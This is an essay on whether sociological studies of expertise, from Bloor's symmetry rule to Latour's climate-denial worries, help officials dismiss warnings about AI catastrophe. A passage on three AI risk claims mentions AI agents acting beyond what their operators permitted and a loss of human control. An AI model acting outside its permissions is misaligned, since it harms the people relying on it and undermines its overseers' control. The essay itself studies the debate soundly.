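# Does Deconstructing AI Risk Expertise Help People Dismiss Real Risks?

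## Symmetry in the study of science, and the claims made about AI catastrophe

Science and technology studies (STS) is the social study of how people make, trust and use scientific knowledge and technology. Its researchers observe laboratories, read committee papers and interview the parties to scientific disputes to try to explain how certain people come to count as experts. Some of them have recently begun studying the experts who warn of AI catastrophe, claiming that advanced AI could cause mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. In STS, deconstructing expertise means showing the social conditions (funding, networks, institutions, rhetoric) that give an expert claim its authority. It does not imply that the claim is wrong.

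Suppose a sociologist publishes such a study of AI risk experts. She traces the donors who paid for the early institutes, the friendships that got a few people meetings with ministers, and the open letters signed by famous people. She offers no view on whether the warnings are sound, because she did not study that. A year later, an official deciding whether to pay for safety testing of AI systems cites her in a memo, arguing that the ministry can ignore these experts because they owe their standing to money and connections. It is not obvious whether he misread her or whether his argument follows from her method.

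The case is invented, but similar things have happened. *Captives of Controversy* (Scott, Richards and Martin, 1990) describes how Scott tried to stay neutral about a plan to import live foot-and-mouth virus into an Australian laboratory. Farmers who opposed the plan circulated her papers, and the laboratory's supporters called the work partisan. In 2004 the French sociologist Bruno Latour wrote that he worried his field had given similar help to people who deny climate change. Any judgement on the official has to start with what the sociologist's method commits her to.

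### Bloor's symmetry rule

The method began at Edinburgh University in the 1970s, among scholars with more scientific training than their critics tend to assume. Barry Barnes had been a research chemist and Steven Shapin a biologist, and David Bloor had studied mathematics, philosophy and experimental psychology. Bloor set out their approach, which he named the strong programme, in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976).

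He was attacking a division of labour that the philosopher Larry Laudan later stated as the rule that sociologists may explain a belief only where its rational merits cannot (quoted in Freedman, 2005, *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*). On that view, sociology explains why people get things wrong, and nobody needs a sociologist to explain why astronomers think the Earth moves.

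Bloor replaced this with four rules. Explanations should identify causes, cover both true and false beliefs, and apply to sociology itself. The remaining rule is symmetry, which Kusch, in *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*, quotes in Bloor's words: "The same types of cause would explain say, true and false beliefs."

Brian Martin, one of the three writers on captivity, took a symmetrical approach to the long dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water. He found dozens of sociological studies of the dispute, and almost all of them assumed that fluoridation was scientifically correct and asked only what was wrong with its opponents. The answers included low education, political conservatism, age, alienation and confusion. Martin asked why people on both sides held their views, including the dentists and health officials who supported fluoridation. He didn't have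 to think the opponents were right to do this. He drank large amounts of fluoridated water before he studied the subject, and he reports that he kept drinking it afterward.

Scott and colleagues write that a researcher of this kind may or may not believe there is a scientific truth underneath the dispute, but sets the question aside for the social analysis. This approach is usually called methodological relativism, and Pinch, a sociologist of science, calls it the minimum requirement for empirical work in the field. Similarly, a demographer can count churchgoers without having an opinion on the existence of God.

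Critics have often taken the rule to mean something much stronger. The philosopher Paul Boghossian attributes to the Edinburgh school the thesis that there are many radically different but "equally valid" ways of knowing the world. When Briatte put this to Bloor in *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), Bloor called it a fantasy of the critics and said he asked only for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs. He added that the symmetry rule presupposes a division of beliefs into true and false, so it could hardly deny that division. Barnes and Bloor had already limited the rule in 1982, in a line that the website Future Based reproduces. They put all beliefs on an equal footing only "with respect to the causes of their credibility".

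Short versions of the symmetry principle tend to obscure Bloor's meaning. Nerlich (2021) cites one, that STS treats all beliefs, true and false, "in the same terms", and says she has never quite understood the principle. Her confusion is understandable, because the phrase might mean that all beliefs deserve the same credit, when Bloor meant only that the same kinds of cause explain them all.

His defence works for the method, but less well for everything the Edinburgh school wrote, because Barnes and Bloor also held a philosophical doctrine, which Kusch separates from the method. The doctrine is that no standards are "really rational as distinct from merely locally accepted as such", which is a claim about rationality itself rather than advice on how to run a study. It has drawn serious objections. *The Problem of Relativism in the Sociology of (Scientific) Knowledge* (Schantz and Seidel,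 2011) includes the philosopher Harvey Siegel's charge that the doctrine is incoherent. Roughly, he argues that a rival sociology might explain the same beliefs differently, and a relativist would then have trouble saying why his own account is the scientific one. Barnes, in the same volume, defends the doctrine as an extension of the scientific attitude. The sociologist in the invented case doesn't need to settle this dispute, because she can follow the rule of method even if she thinks the doctrine is false.

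Freedman's objection has to be answered because it targets the symmetry rule itself, which holds that the same types of cause should explain true and false beliefs. Freedman grants, for the sake of argument, that all standards of good reasoning have social origins, as table manners do. People still follow those standards, and sometimes a person believes something only because she checked it against them. Her belief then has a different sort of cause from one that comes from a grudge or a mind-altering drug. Either "same type" is broad enough to cover all these causes, in which case it means very little, or the rule is false.

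This objection can be partly answered. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes Bloor's rule that "there will be other types of causes apart from social ones", and Freedman herself accepts that Barnes and Bloor recognise good reasons within a given culture. So a symmetrical explanation may cite evidence and argument, provided it looks for them on both sides. Her complaint that nobody has said what counts as a "type" of cause seems right, though, and it matters for AI. Some experts came to fear advanced AI after working through an argument or an experimental result, and others may have picked up the view from colleagues or funders. A study that records only the influence of colleagues and funders leaves out other causes, and readers could easily conclude that argument and evidence played no part.

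The official's memo breaks the symmetry rule more seriously. He explains the experts' belief by money and connections but treats his own doubt as good sense. This is the old division of labour, with AI experts in the place of the fluoride opponents. A symmetrical study would also examine who pays the doubters, where they trained and what they have read.

### Describing, criticising, disagreeing and dismissing

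Much of the confusion about such studies comes from treating four different acts as one, and real documents help to separate them. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI training and warned of "loss of control of our civilization". The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco followed with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study technology and its politics, name the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among the signers of one or both documents. That September Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament.

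A sociologist studying how the statement gained authority might show that its single sentence, which gave no mechanism, date or probability, allowed people who agreed on little else to sign it, or that Hinton's name brought it attention that an unknown researcher's would not have. Either finding could be true whether AI is very dangerous or harmless.

Criticism assesses how well a claim is supported. Bareis and colleagues start with description, asking what tacit assumptions underlie scenarios of AI beyond human control, and then turn to criticism. After reading 81 peer-reviewed papers, they object that many make bold claims with little support or define dangerous AI by consciousness and self-awareness. If they are right, those papers argue badly, but people could still lose control of AI. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, and better arguments may exist outside the 81 papers.

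Someone who disagrees has assessed the claim and concluded that it is false, or far less probable than its supporters think. She might accept that the signers are sincere and well informed but think a step in their reasoning fails. Disagreement can justify doing nothing. For example, an official who examined the case for safety testing and found the danger negligible would be entitled to spend the money elsewhere.

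Dismissing a claim means treating it as not worth weighing or acting on. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reads the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as coming close to this in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. It finds that he often waves critics of technology away as "Luddites" or "communists" and ties their fears to Frankenstein and the Terminator. Some dismissal is unavoidable. No ministry can weigh every warning it receives, so officials sort them by rough signs such as credentials and track record. This is why a study of credentials has some influence on them. If an official listened to experts only because of their standing, an account of how they got that standing bears on his only reason for listening.

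The sociologist supplied only a description, and the official went straight from it to dismissal. Scholars sometimes go beyond description, however. Bareis and colleagues say openly that judgements of plausibility give political legitimacy to some imagined futures and take it from others, and they recommend shifting attention from the worst possible outcomes to how AI is being built into society now. This is not dismissal, because it is advice about what deserves attention and follows a long reading of the literature. An official who quoted the advice without doing that reading would still be dismissing those outcomes.

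### Three claims of rising strength

The memo also treats "AI risk experts" as people with one message, when at least three different claims travel under that name.

The most modest claim about AI catastrophe is that AI agents do harm by acting in ways their operators did not permit. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, for instance by running code or sending messages. Safety researchers and the companies that build these systems both make this claim. By late 2026 few people deny that such harm can happen, and the argument is mostly about how often it happens, how bad it is and who is to blame. Scholars who distrust humanlike descriptions of AI are likely to object to the wording, arguing that "the agent acted" moves responsibility away from the firm that released it. Someone can object to this account of the harm and still press for stricter rules.

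A stronger claim is that people will lose control of AI systems and that very many will die as a result. The 2023 open letter points towards this claim, though its phrase about civilization leaves the number of deaths unstated. Bengio, who is among the claim's best-known advocates, later chaired one of the European Commission's working groups on a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bareis and colleagues report two reasons that opponents give. Some call the possibility scientifically unfounded. Others say that discussing it takes money, talent and regulatory effort away from harms already under way, such as the concentration of power in a few technology companies or the policing of vulnerable groups with AI tools. The second reason is about priorities, so a person could hold it and still think the danger is real.

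The strongest claim is that humanity dies out, and people state it with very different degrees of confidence. The one-sentence statement says that the risk deserves priority, so someone who put the probability at one in a hundred could honestly sign it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation in this field, goes much further. In the 2025 text that Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse, it asserts that a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people, with goals at odds with theirs) would be motivated to "disempower and wipe out humanity". Refuting MIRI's claim would not refute the more modest claim in the one-sentence statement.

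Andreessen is on the other side. His manifesto presents technology as the answer to every material problem, and fear and regulation as the enemy. The literature does not always place people in these camps reliably. Bareis and colleagues, for example, list him among the people whose ties to Vice President JD Vance helped to move "the AI X-risk agenda" (short for existential risk) to the centre of American policy. That is hard to reconcile with his manifesto, which fits much better with Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading of him as directly opposed to the existential-risk camp.

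In the usual account, extinction would begin with AI systems acting outside their authority and then pass through a loss of control. The strongest of the three claims therefore depends on the weaker ones, but not the reverse, so doubts about extinction do not weaken the case for testing agents. An agent that exceeds its permissions shows that one early step can occur, but is little evidence about the later ones. An official who cites a study of extinction warnings as a reason not to test agents is making a logical mistake, whether or not the study's sociology is sound.

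The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) fits none of these positions neatly. It works with communities that technology has harmed, and Oldenburg and Papyshev use its 2022 research philosophy as their example of critical AI scholarship. They chose one text per camp, so their reading does not settle what every critical scholar thinks. By their account, DAIR asks in this text who decides what gets built and defends the right to refuse harmful systems, without warning of extinction or promising growth. Strictly, declining to take up the extinction claim is closer to dismissal than to disagreement. But a research institute may choose its subject and has no duty to assess every warning, whereas a ministry responsible for public safety has less freedom to choose.

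## How the worry arose over climate denial

In March 2003 American newspapers reported on a confidential memo by Frank Luntz, a pollster who advised the Republican Party on its choice of words. Luntz thought the environment was the domestic issue on which President George W. Bush was most vulnerable. He warned that the scientific debate about global warming was closing against the party but had not yet closed, and he urged Republicans to encourage the public to think that scientists still disagreed. The Environmental Working Group, a campaigning organisation in Washington, had obtained the memo, according to *USA: Memo Exposes Bush's New Greenwash Strategy*, a press report carried by CorpWatch.

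Bruno Latour quoted Luntz a few weeks later in a lecture he wrote for Stanford University. He was one of the best-known people in STS and had spent much of his career describing how scientists establish facts. He published the lecture as *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (Latour, 2004), which is the usual starting point for the charge that the field helped climate deniers.

### Latour's argument

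Latour knew the memo from an editorial in the *New York Times*. The editorial quoted Luntz telling Republicans to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue", even though Luntz seemed to accept that most scientists blamed human pollution for the warming. Latour saw a manufactured controversy, a dispute that politicians present to the public as scientific after specialists have settled it. He also recognised the method, because he had spent years showing how much uncertainty goes into making a fact, and he too had treated it as a primary issue. He writes that he never exactly aimed to fool the public about a closed argument, but then asks, "or did I?"

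As Bruno Latour remembered it, his aim was to free people from claims that experts had declared settled too early. By 2003 he feared instead that people would reject good evidence because they took it for bias. He said that American doctoral students were still learning that nobody has unbiased access to the truth, while "dangerous extremists" used the same argument against evidence that could save lives.

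He then compares social critique with conspiracy theories. A book claiming that no plane hit the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 had become a bestseller, and a neighbour in his French village thought him naive for believing that terrorists had attacked the United States. Latour thinks the neighbour reasons like a student who has read the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu too quickly. Both assume that people's stated reasons are a cover for something else, then explain events by powerful agents working out of sight. The only difference is that the neighbour names the CIA and the student names capitalism or discourse. Latour calls conspiracy theories an absurd deformation of academic arguments, but he thinks academics should recognise their own methods in them.

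The comparison is weak evidence of influence, because two people can reason the same way without one having taught the other. Latour grants in a footnote that conspiracy theories have always existed. He finds it new that they claim to imitate so much scientific proof, which suggests that conspiracy theorists were copying scientists at least as much as they were copying critics of science. He also admits that his material consists of "tiny cues, nagging doubts, disturbing telltale signs". He does not identify any climate denier who had read a work of science studies.

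Many readers have taken the essay as a recantation. Sassower (2022), in *Why Does Latour the Postmodern Critic Still Matter?*, reads it more carefully, as an example of the self-criticism that sociologists of science ask of one another. Latour says he is not trying "to swear that I will never be a constructivist any more". Constructivists hold, roughly, that scientists build facts through work, instruments and institutions. He compares himself to an officer who checks whether the army's equipment still suits the threats it faces, and says this doesn't mean the army was wrong before.

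He argues that critics have been making two incompatible moves without noticing. When they dislike a belief, such as a religion, they say its object is an empty screen onto which believers project their wishes. When they want to explain how the believers behave, they turn to economics, genetics or social class and treat those fields' findings as beyond question. They never apply either move to the things they care about, and neither does the official in the invented case.

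Latour does not defend Bloor's symmetry rule, though this makes him sound as if he does. He says that science studies first tried to explain scientific facts socially and failed, because gravity and neurotransmitters, for example, could not be reduced to the interests of the people who studied them. Bloor would hardly have accepted this history of the field. So when Latour made the most famous confession in STS, he thought the method under suspicion had already failed.

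Latour's remedy is to study what he calls matters of concern. A matter of fact, for him, is a finished object that people talk about without mentioning the instruments, institutions and arguments that support it. A matter of concern is the same object with all of those included. His example is the space shuttle *Columbia*, which most people took for granted until it broke up in February 2003. When investigators spread the debris out in a hall to find out what had gone wrong, everyone could see how many things had to work together for a shuttle to fly. Latour argues that a critic who studies facts this way should leave them looking more solid, and that anything people build is fragile and needs their care.

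For global warming, this would presumably mean describing the weather stations, computer models and expert reviews behind the finding, so that readers had better reasons to trust it. Latour doesn't attempt this in the essay. He mentions global warming again only in passing, and gives more space to the shuttle, a jug that the philosopher Martin Heidegger wrote about, and a 1950 paper by the computing pioneer Alan Turing.

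### Did STS cause climate denial?

People who cite Latour against his own field can mean that STS caused climate denial, that it supplied arguments which deniers then used, or only that its arguments resemble those of deniers. These claims need different evidence. Latour's essay mostly offers evidence of a resemblance, although its metaphor of smuggled weapons implies that something passed from one group to the other.

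The best-known account of where the doubt came from is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017), in *STS as Science or Politics*, summarise its finding that people can keep up the appearance of a live controversy for policymakers and the public even when scientists largely agree. The book's subtitle attributes this to "a handful of scientists" and covers issues from tobacco smoke to global warming. These scientists worked on tobacco before they worked on the climate. The tobacco companies began disputing the evidence on smoking in the 1950s, some twenty years before Bloor published his symmetry rule, so STS can't have given them the idea, though it might have helped such campaigns later.

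Sismondo (2017), in *Post-truth?*, an editorial for the field's leading journal, gives the more recent case of Scott Pruitt, whom Donald Trump chose to run the Environmental Protection Agency. As attorney general of Oklahoma, Pruitt had sent the agency letters that lawyers for Devon Energy, an oil and gas company, had written for him. Sismondo describes this as a common industry approach, which tobacco and pharmaceutical companies have also used. The motive and the money are visible in the letters, and a sociological theory would explain nothing more about them.

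Scholars who have looked for a causal link have found little evidence of one. *Science Studies and its Mea Culpas*, an essay on confessions like Latour's, reports no evidence of a direct link between science studies and post-truth politics, or even an incidental one. The philosopher Lee McIntyre has argued that the political right adopted the deconstruction of science from postmodern writers, but *Innocent, Guilty or Reluctant Midwife?* (Pellizzoni 2019) calls his account debatable. John Law, a founder of one of the main schools in STS, doubts that the field has that much influence. In a 2017 contribution to *EASST Review*, the European STS association's newsletter, he calls it "just a sideshow" in politics.

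Michael Lynch, a former editor of the same journal, gives the most scathing response in *STS, symmetry and post-truth* (2017), where he calls it "the height of hubris" to suggest that STS gave rise to the rhetoric of manufactured controversy. But he leaves open whether any causal chain runs from STS to the tactics of climate sceptics. Answering that would require finding out what the strategists had read and whom they had consulted. Present evidence gives very little support to the claim that STS caused denial, and the chronology of the tobacco campaign is strong evidence against the bolder versions.

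### What climate sceptics took from science studies

The claim that STS supplied usable arguments is more plausible, but the Luntz memo is a weaker example of this than it first appears. The *New York Times* quoted only part of the sentence that alarmed Latour. Halperin (2013), writing in the *Huffington Post*, gives the rest. After telling Republicans to make uncertainty a primary issue in the debate, Luntz tells them to "defer to scientists and other experts in the field". In a passage quoted in *environmental spin memo*, an online discussion from the week the story broke, he also advises the party to recruit sympathetic experts and give them a bigger part in its message, because people trust scientists more than politicians.

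That changes what the memo is evidence of. Someone who had learned from STS that expert authority rests on networks and institutions might have advised Republicans to attack that authority, but Luntz advised them to use it. His plan worked only if voters kept trusting science and believed that scientists hadn't made up their minds. He later distanced himself from the memo, as Frontline's *Frank Luntz* notes. Pruitt's public position was similar. He said there was not yet enough evidence that human activity was changing the climate, a position that fits someone who accepts scientific evidence but demands an unusually large amount of it.

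A study of science can still help someone like Pruitt. Many people think that real science is certain and that real scientists are unanimous. An honest description of how an expert panel reaches agreement will show compromise, judgement and small numbers of people doing most of the work. Readers who expect certainty and unanimity will conclude that the panel has failed. The sociologist never says so, and probably thinks those expectations are nonsense, but her description gives these readers half of their argument.

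Mike Hulme is a British climate scientist who turned to studying how climate knowledge is made. In 2010 he and Martin Mahony reviewed the research on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. They objected to the popular claim that 2,500 scientists had jointly concluded that humans were influencing the climate, noting that only a few dozen specialists had reached that judgement. The Canadian columnist Lawrence Solomon, a critic of climate science, reported this as an insider's admission that the consensus was phoney. Hulme replied that he had criticised commentators who exaggerated the number, and had never accused the IPCC of misleading anyone.

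A few dozen specialists in the relevant field are the right people to judge a finding, and thousands of others would add little. Solomon's argument relied on readers believing that a finding is only as good as the number of people who signed it, which neither STS nor climate science holds. He was still able to use Hulme's study to make that argument, and Hulme's correction probably reached fewer people than Solomon's column did.

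In February 2010 the philosopher Jerome Ravetz wrote a guest article for *Watts Up With That*, a popular climate-sceptic blog. He used it to explain "Climategate", the publication of emails taken from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, in terms of post-normal science. He had developed this notion with Silvio Funtowicz to describe research on questions where the facts are uncertain, people disagree about values, the stakes are high and a decision can't wait. Ravetz, a theorist of science, was offering a ready-made argument to the people Latour was worried about. Many of the readers who commented rejected it because they thought climate scientists had abandoned the normal scientific method, and post-normal science sounded to them like an excuse for doing so.

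Steve Fuller, a sociologist and philosopher of science, gives another example, though it concerns evolution. In *Is STS all talk and no walk?*, Fuller (2017) says that climate change deniers and creationists have used the ideas of STS "effectively". He describes *Kitzmiller v. Dover*, an American trial over whether a school board could bring intelligent design, the view that life shows signs of a designer, into biology lessons. The board used arguments from STS, and Fuller testified for it as an expert witness. The board lost, and in his telling the judge relied on the sociological fact that most evolutionary scientists don't regard intelligent design as science.

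Torny and Pontille (2017), who study how journals flag and retract papers, suggest that the movement to reform science could be much more useful than STS to people who want to deny or defund research. A politician who wants to discredit a field can point to its retractions without using any theory.

These cases support a modest version of the claim. Sceptics have used work on the social side of climate science, and at least one scholar has offered it to them. They seem to have found plain facts about how experts work most useful, such as Hulme's point about a few dozen specialists. The theory had little appeal, because most sceptics present themselves as defenders of proper science.

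### The argument over post-truth

That leaves the resemblance, which scholars in the field argued about in 2016 and 2017. Oxford Dictionaries made "post-truth" its word of 2016, the year of the Brexit referendum and Trump's election, and defined it as circumstances in which objective facts shape public opinion less than emotion and personal belief. That December, Fuller published a short essay urging STS scholars to embrace post-truth as their own symmetry principle applied to everything. Sismondo disagreed in his editorial, and Fuller responded a few months later that post-truth was "the offspring that the field has been always trying to disown".

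Fuller lists four ideas that he credits STS with spreading, if not inventing. The first is that science is what results once a paper is published, regardless of what went into producing it. The second is that scientific truth is a temporary arrangement that later scientists will overturn if they do their job. The third is that consensus must be constantly manufactured and maintained, mostly out of sight in peer review. The fourth is that the meaning of words like "competence" and "expertise" depends on who has power. If climate deniers can use these ideas successfully, he argues, STS ought to be pleased, because people with opposite politics have independently confirmed them. In his view, scholars may oppose the deniers on political grounds but have no business accusing them of misusing the method. He dismisses Latour's essay as a "notorious" apology.

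The weak point is the word "confirmed", because persuading people shows only that an argument is persuasive. Tobacco companies persuaded many smokers for years, but that did not confirm their claims about lungs. Fuller might answer that his four ideas concern how science gains authority, so success in gaining or destroying authority is the right test. That may be true of some of them, but it does not support the deniers' conclusion about the climate.

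He has a better point against Oreskes. He complains that her work treats scientific consensus as something that emerges naturally and controversy as something that people stage, and so breaks with what STS has been trying to do for fifty years. He is right that Bloor would not begin this way. But a historian who asks the same questions about both sides doesn't have to get the same answers. If she found that one side had been checking temperature records and the other had been signing letters drafted by an oil company's lawyers, she could say so and still have treated both sides alike.

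Sismondo replied to Fuller that STS has shown that making knowledge takes infrastructure, effort, ingenuity and ways of checking claims. When scholars in the field say that a scientific result could have been otherwise, they rarely mean that it could easily have been. He wrote that a Twitter account does not make knowledge. He also rejected Latour's conclusion by name, and denied that symmetry makes critique run out of steam.

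In a second reply, *Not a very slippery slope* (Sismondo, 2017), he disowned the idea that science begins with publication, since so much of STS consists of watching research before anyone publishes it. He accepted Fuller's other three ideas in a plainer form, as the claims that truths, consensus and standards are contingent, but denied that post-truth politics has anything to do with them. He argued that typical cases of post-truth politics are rumours with emotional appeal, such as the story that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, and that they can collapse as quickly as they spread. He and his assistant Heather Poechman also read the 60 most prominent websites that characterised post-truth and identified five themes, including opinions counting for more than facts, casual dishonesty and falling trust in traditional media. Sismondo saw no reason to connect any of the five with STS. However,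 the survey shows what commentators meant by "post-truth", not where politicians got their arguments.

His distinction between hard-won knowledge and easy rumour also fits climate denial badly, because the denial that Oreskes and Conway describe took decades of work. Collins and colleagues made this objection in general terms. They wrote that post-truth is hard work too, citing the efforts of Trump's supporters and the work Joseph Goebbels put into Nazi propaganda. Effort alone therefore can't separate science from its imitation. They thought STS should ask which kinds of work sustain each, and they recommended Collins and Evans's own programme, the third wave, for doing this.

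Collins and his colleagues first say only that there is a "clear resonance" between STS positions and post-truth politics, whether or not one influenced the other. But they also say that by blurring the line between science and politics, STS made room for every kind of politics, including that of the radical right. This sounds a lot like a causal claim, and they give no evidence that anyone on the radical right took advantage of that opening. Their strongest argument is about STS researchers themselves, who are shocked when oil companies pay scientists to fake a controversy. If these researchers thought science was only another form of politics, Collins and his colleagues argue, they would oppose the companies without being shocked. So they already believe in real expertise, and they ought to be able to say what it is.

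Lynch thinks that both Fuller and the Cardiff group lost sight of what symmetry meant and turned a rule for explaining disputes into a way of taking sides in them. Saying that a dispute could have ended differently is not the same as saying that it did, or should have. A study that debunked the established side and promoted the underdogs would invert the old sociology of error, and Lynch says that if this version of symmetry is widespread in STS, "a misunderstanding runs through the field". He thinks it at least as likely that most researchers have dropped symmetry for more committed positions.

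This is a good defence of the rule, and a scholar can fairly reply that he did not mean it to be used that way. But the reply does less to address the consequences of misreading the rule. If trained researchers can mistake symmetry for a licence to debunk, an official who wants to cut a budget can do so even more easily. The resemblance between STS and denial is real but shallow, since both draw attention to uncertainty, interests and the work behind a consensus. The denier goes on to conclude that the consensus is unreliable. This is a debunking inference, which moves from the social causes of a belief to its probable falsehood, and Bloor's rule does not support it.

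### Criticism of Latour since

Some later writers have rejected the idea that STS is to blame. Jasanoff (2020), in *No Funeral Bells*, says that linking STS to climate denial does no justice to the field or to what it has learned about public reasoning. She attributes the charge partly to nostalgia, since politics was never ruled by pure truth before sociologists arrived. Hoffman (2018), in *The Responsibilities and Obligations of STS in a Moment of Post-Truth Demagoguery*, set out to ease his colleagues' anxiety that they had paved the way for right-wing authoritarianism. Others are more critical of the field. Holman (2020), in *STS, Post-truth, and the Rediscovery of Bullshit*, finds that it lacks the theoretical resources to criticise post-truth politics, and William Lynch (2022), in *Does Post-truth Expand or Restrict Political Choice?*, objects that symmetry has kept scholars from exposing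 ideology. The accusation was still current in May 2026, when the journal *Science, Technology and Society* published *Post-truth, Anti-science, and the Science Wars*, which asks whether the field needs a new agenda.

Latour's own position on climate has also been criticised, by Stamenkovic in *The contradictions and dangers of bruno latour's conception of climate science*. A contradiction is easy to find in Latour's 2004 essay. Near the beginning he asks why it burns his tongue to say that global warming is a fact "whether you like it or not", and why he can't simply say that the argument is closed. Some twenty pages later he criticises people who insist on facts in exactly those words, and compares them to demonstrators shouting that America must be loved or left. By the end he has decided that declaring the argument closed would be a poor thing to do.

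Luntz's strategy depended on keeping a debate open, so anyone who wants to answer it has to be able to say when a debate is over and why. Latour says that a thing can be very sturdy if nobody limits in advance the number of participants who hold it together, and that a fact must be assembled by "due process". He leaves that process to another book, so a reader of the essay alone would not know whether an oil company's scientists count among the participants.

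*Science Studies and its Mea Culpas* found no causal link, but it endorses an earlier complaint by the physicist Alan Sokal. Sokal, who is on the political left and is famous for getting a hoax article into the cultural studies journal *Social Text*, feared that science studies would leave the left less able to answer its anti-scientific opponents. On this view, science studies did harm by weakening the people who should have been arguing with the deniers, whether or not any denier had read Latour. Latour gave first-hand evidence for this when he described his burning tongue. He believed that the planet was warming, but his training made it hard for him to say so. Michael Lynch would reply that the symmetry rule didn't stop him, since it leaves researchers free to keep their convictions. That is true of the rule, but Latour was describing a habit that he thought whole doctoral programmes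 were still teaching.

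## Whether a symmetrical study helps the less credible side

Lynch was defending the symmetry rule as a guide to how a researcher should work. Scott and colleagues asked how other people use her study once it is finished. In their experience, one side of the dispute usually captures it, using it for its own purposes whatever the researcher intended. They also predicted which side, writing that a symmetrical study is "almost always more useful to the side with less scientific credibility". If that is right, the sociologist in the invented case could have guessed beforehand what sort of official would cite her.

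### Three studies and their readers

Pam Scott knew almost nothing about the Australian Animal Health Laboratory when she chose it as a case study. The government had approved it in 1974 as a place to diagnose livestock diseases that Australia did not have, and few people outside the project paid attention until 1981. That year farmers learned that CSIRO, the national research organisation, had permission to bring in live foot-and-mouth virus. An outbreak would have immediately closed the country's export markets for meat and livestock. The laboratory's supporters, mostly veterinary scientists and officials, called the farmers emotional and irrational. Its opponents accused CSIRO of empire-building.

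Scott had no stake in the outcome. But the first person to help her was an insider who opposed the laboratory and told her which documents to ask for, and CSIRO opened its files only on the condition that she clear anything she wrote with it. She found that politics and values had shaped the decisions of the laboratory's supporters too. The farmers had been told that only they were unscientific, so they invited her to speak at their meetings. One supporter of the laboratory called one of her papers a "mischievous beat-up", Australian slang for an exaggerated story.

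Brian Martin found the same pattern when he studied the dispute over fluoridation. He wrote to 51 people in 11 countries, and 36 replied. Supporters and opponents replied at similar rates, but some opponents also sent him stacks of articles and names of people to contact, which no supporter did. He interviewed 11 leading supporters and 6 leading opponents in Australia. About an hour into his interview, one supporter, a Melbourne professor, told Martin he already knew what he would conclude, because he had seen a report of a talk Martin gave on the suppression of dissent. When Martin sent a draft to everyone he had interviewed, five of the six opponents commented. Only two supporters answered, and both wanted to be left out of it. Opponents later circulated his papers, though they complained, as supporters did, that he had given too little credit to the science on their side.

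Edward Groth had a similar reception in the early 1970s without using Bloor's rule. He weighed the scientific evidence on both sides of the fluoride question as a matter of public policy. Opponents eagerly sent him information, supporters tried to discredit him personally, and he eventually left the subject. His experience suggests that declining to endorse the side most specialists back may be enough to provoke this reaction.

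Evelleen Richards studied the claim that large doses of vitamin C help cancer patients. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate, and Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon, believed this, but two trials at the Mayo Clinic had found otherwise. Richards applied the same analysis to how doctors evaluated vitamin C and how they evaluated two conventional drugs, and she sent her paper to both sides. Cameron replied that he might have written it himself, which she found rather disturbing. Charles Moertel, one of the Mayo oncologists, admired the half about vitamin C but called the half about orthodox cancer treatment a diatribe.

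Pauling's institute gave her an office and several months with its files, while the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published both trials, was too busy to see her. Pauling later cited her work in lectures about the Mayo "fraud". When an American government agency invited her to review its draft report on unconventional cancer treatments, she objected that the draft's account of vitamin C was one-sided. She concluded that she, too, had become a captive of the controversy.

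This pattern arises because the orthodox side, which has most specialists behind it, starts with more authority, and a study that treats both sides alike takes some of it away. The other side has little authority to lose and gains a respectable hearing. Because it has fewer credentials, it also has more reason to recruit an independent scholar and give her access to its files. Scott and colleagues add that a researcher who seems neutral is more useful to a partisan than an open ally. The official in the invented case has the same reason to cite a sociologist rather than a lobbyist.

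The three researchers, though, documented who welcomed the studies better than whom the studies helped. Because Pauling was open with her, Richards could describe his side's private motives in detail, while his opponents' motives stayed mostly hidden. She worried that readers would therefore think his side was more biased. The American agency's draft ignored her work. None of the three shows that a study changed a decision.

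A fourth case looks like a counterexample. The sociologists James Petersen and Gerald Markle studied laetrile, an alternative cancer treatment, and described their approach as "causal, impartial and symmetrical". The American Cancer Society then used their work in its list of unproven methods, so the more credible side captured it. Scott and colleagues reply that the study was not symmetrical, because Petersen and Markle separated facts from values and described laetrile's promoters as political and its opponents as scientific. That may be fair, but if every study that helps the orthodox side is found to lack symmetry, no case can count against the generalisation.

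### Whether the method can stay neutral

Harry Collins, who later founded the third wave with Robert Evans, had been through this himself. He and Trevor Pinch had studied the dispute over psychic phenomena, and parapsychologists commended their paper while critics of the field accused them of selective reporting. In *Captives and Victims* (1991), a comment on the captivity paper, Collins agreed that people in a dispute will always place a neutral analyst on the side of the underdog. He rejected only the conclusion that trying to be neutral is therefore pointless. He pointed out that governments call sociologists subversive for finding more poverty than the official account shows. A sociologist who accepted the label would weaken her own findings.

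Collins's solution is to separate how researchers do their work from its effects. A researcher who expects bad effects can drop the project, as some physicists dropped work on nuclear weapons, but bad effects do not make the method flawed. Collins did not mind that his own research comforted parapsychologists, but he worried that charlatans would use it.

In *Who's a Captive?*, Martin, Richards and Scott (1991) replied that a researcher who knows which side a symmetrical study tends to help can't choose that method neutrally. Collins can meet this argument, since an auditor can count surgical deaths without bias even when she knows the count will embarrass one hospital.

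Their point about access is harder for Collins to answer. Taking a symmetrical stance makes it easier to get documents and interviews from the critics of orthodoxy, and a researcher who plans to interview both sides equally may find that one side won't talk. People's reactions to the study have then changed its evidence, so Collins can no longer separate method from effect. A researcher can report who refused and use published records for that side, as Richards did, but the evidence will still be lopsided.

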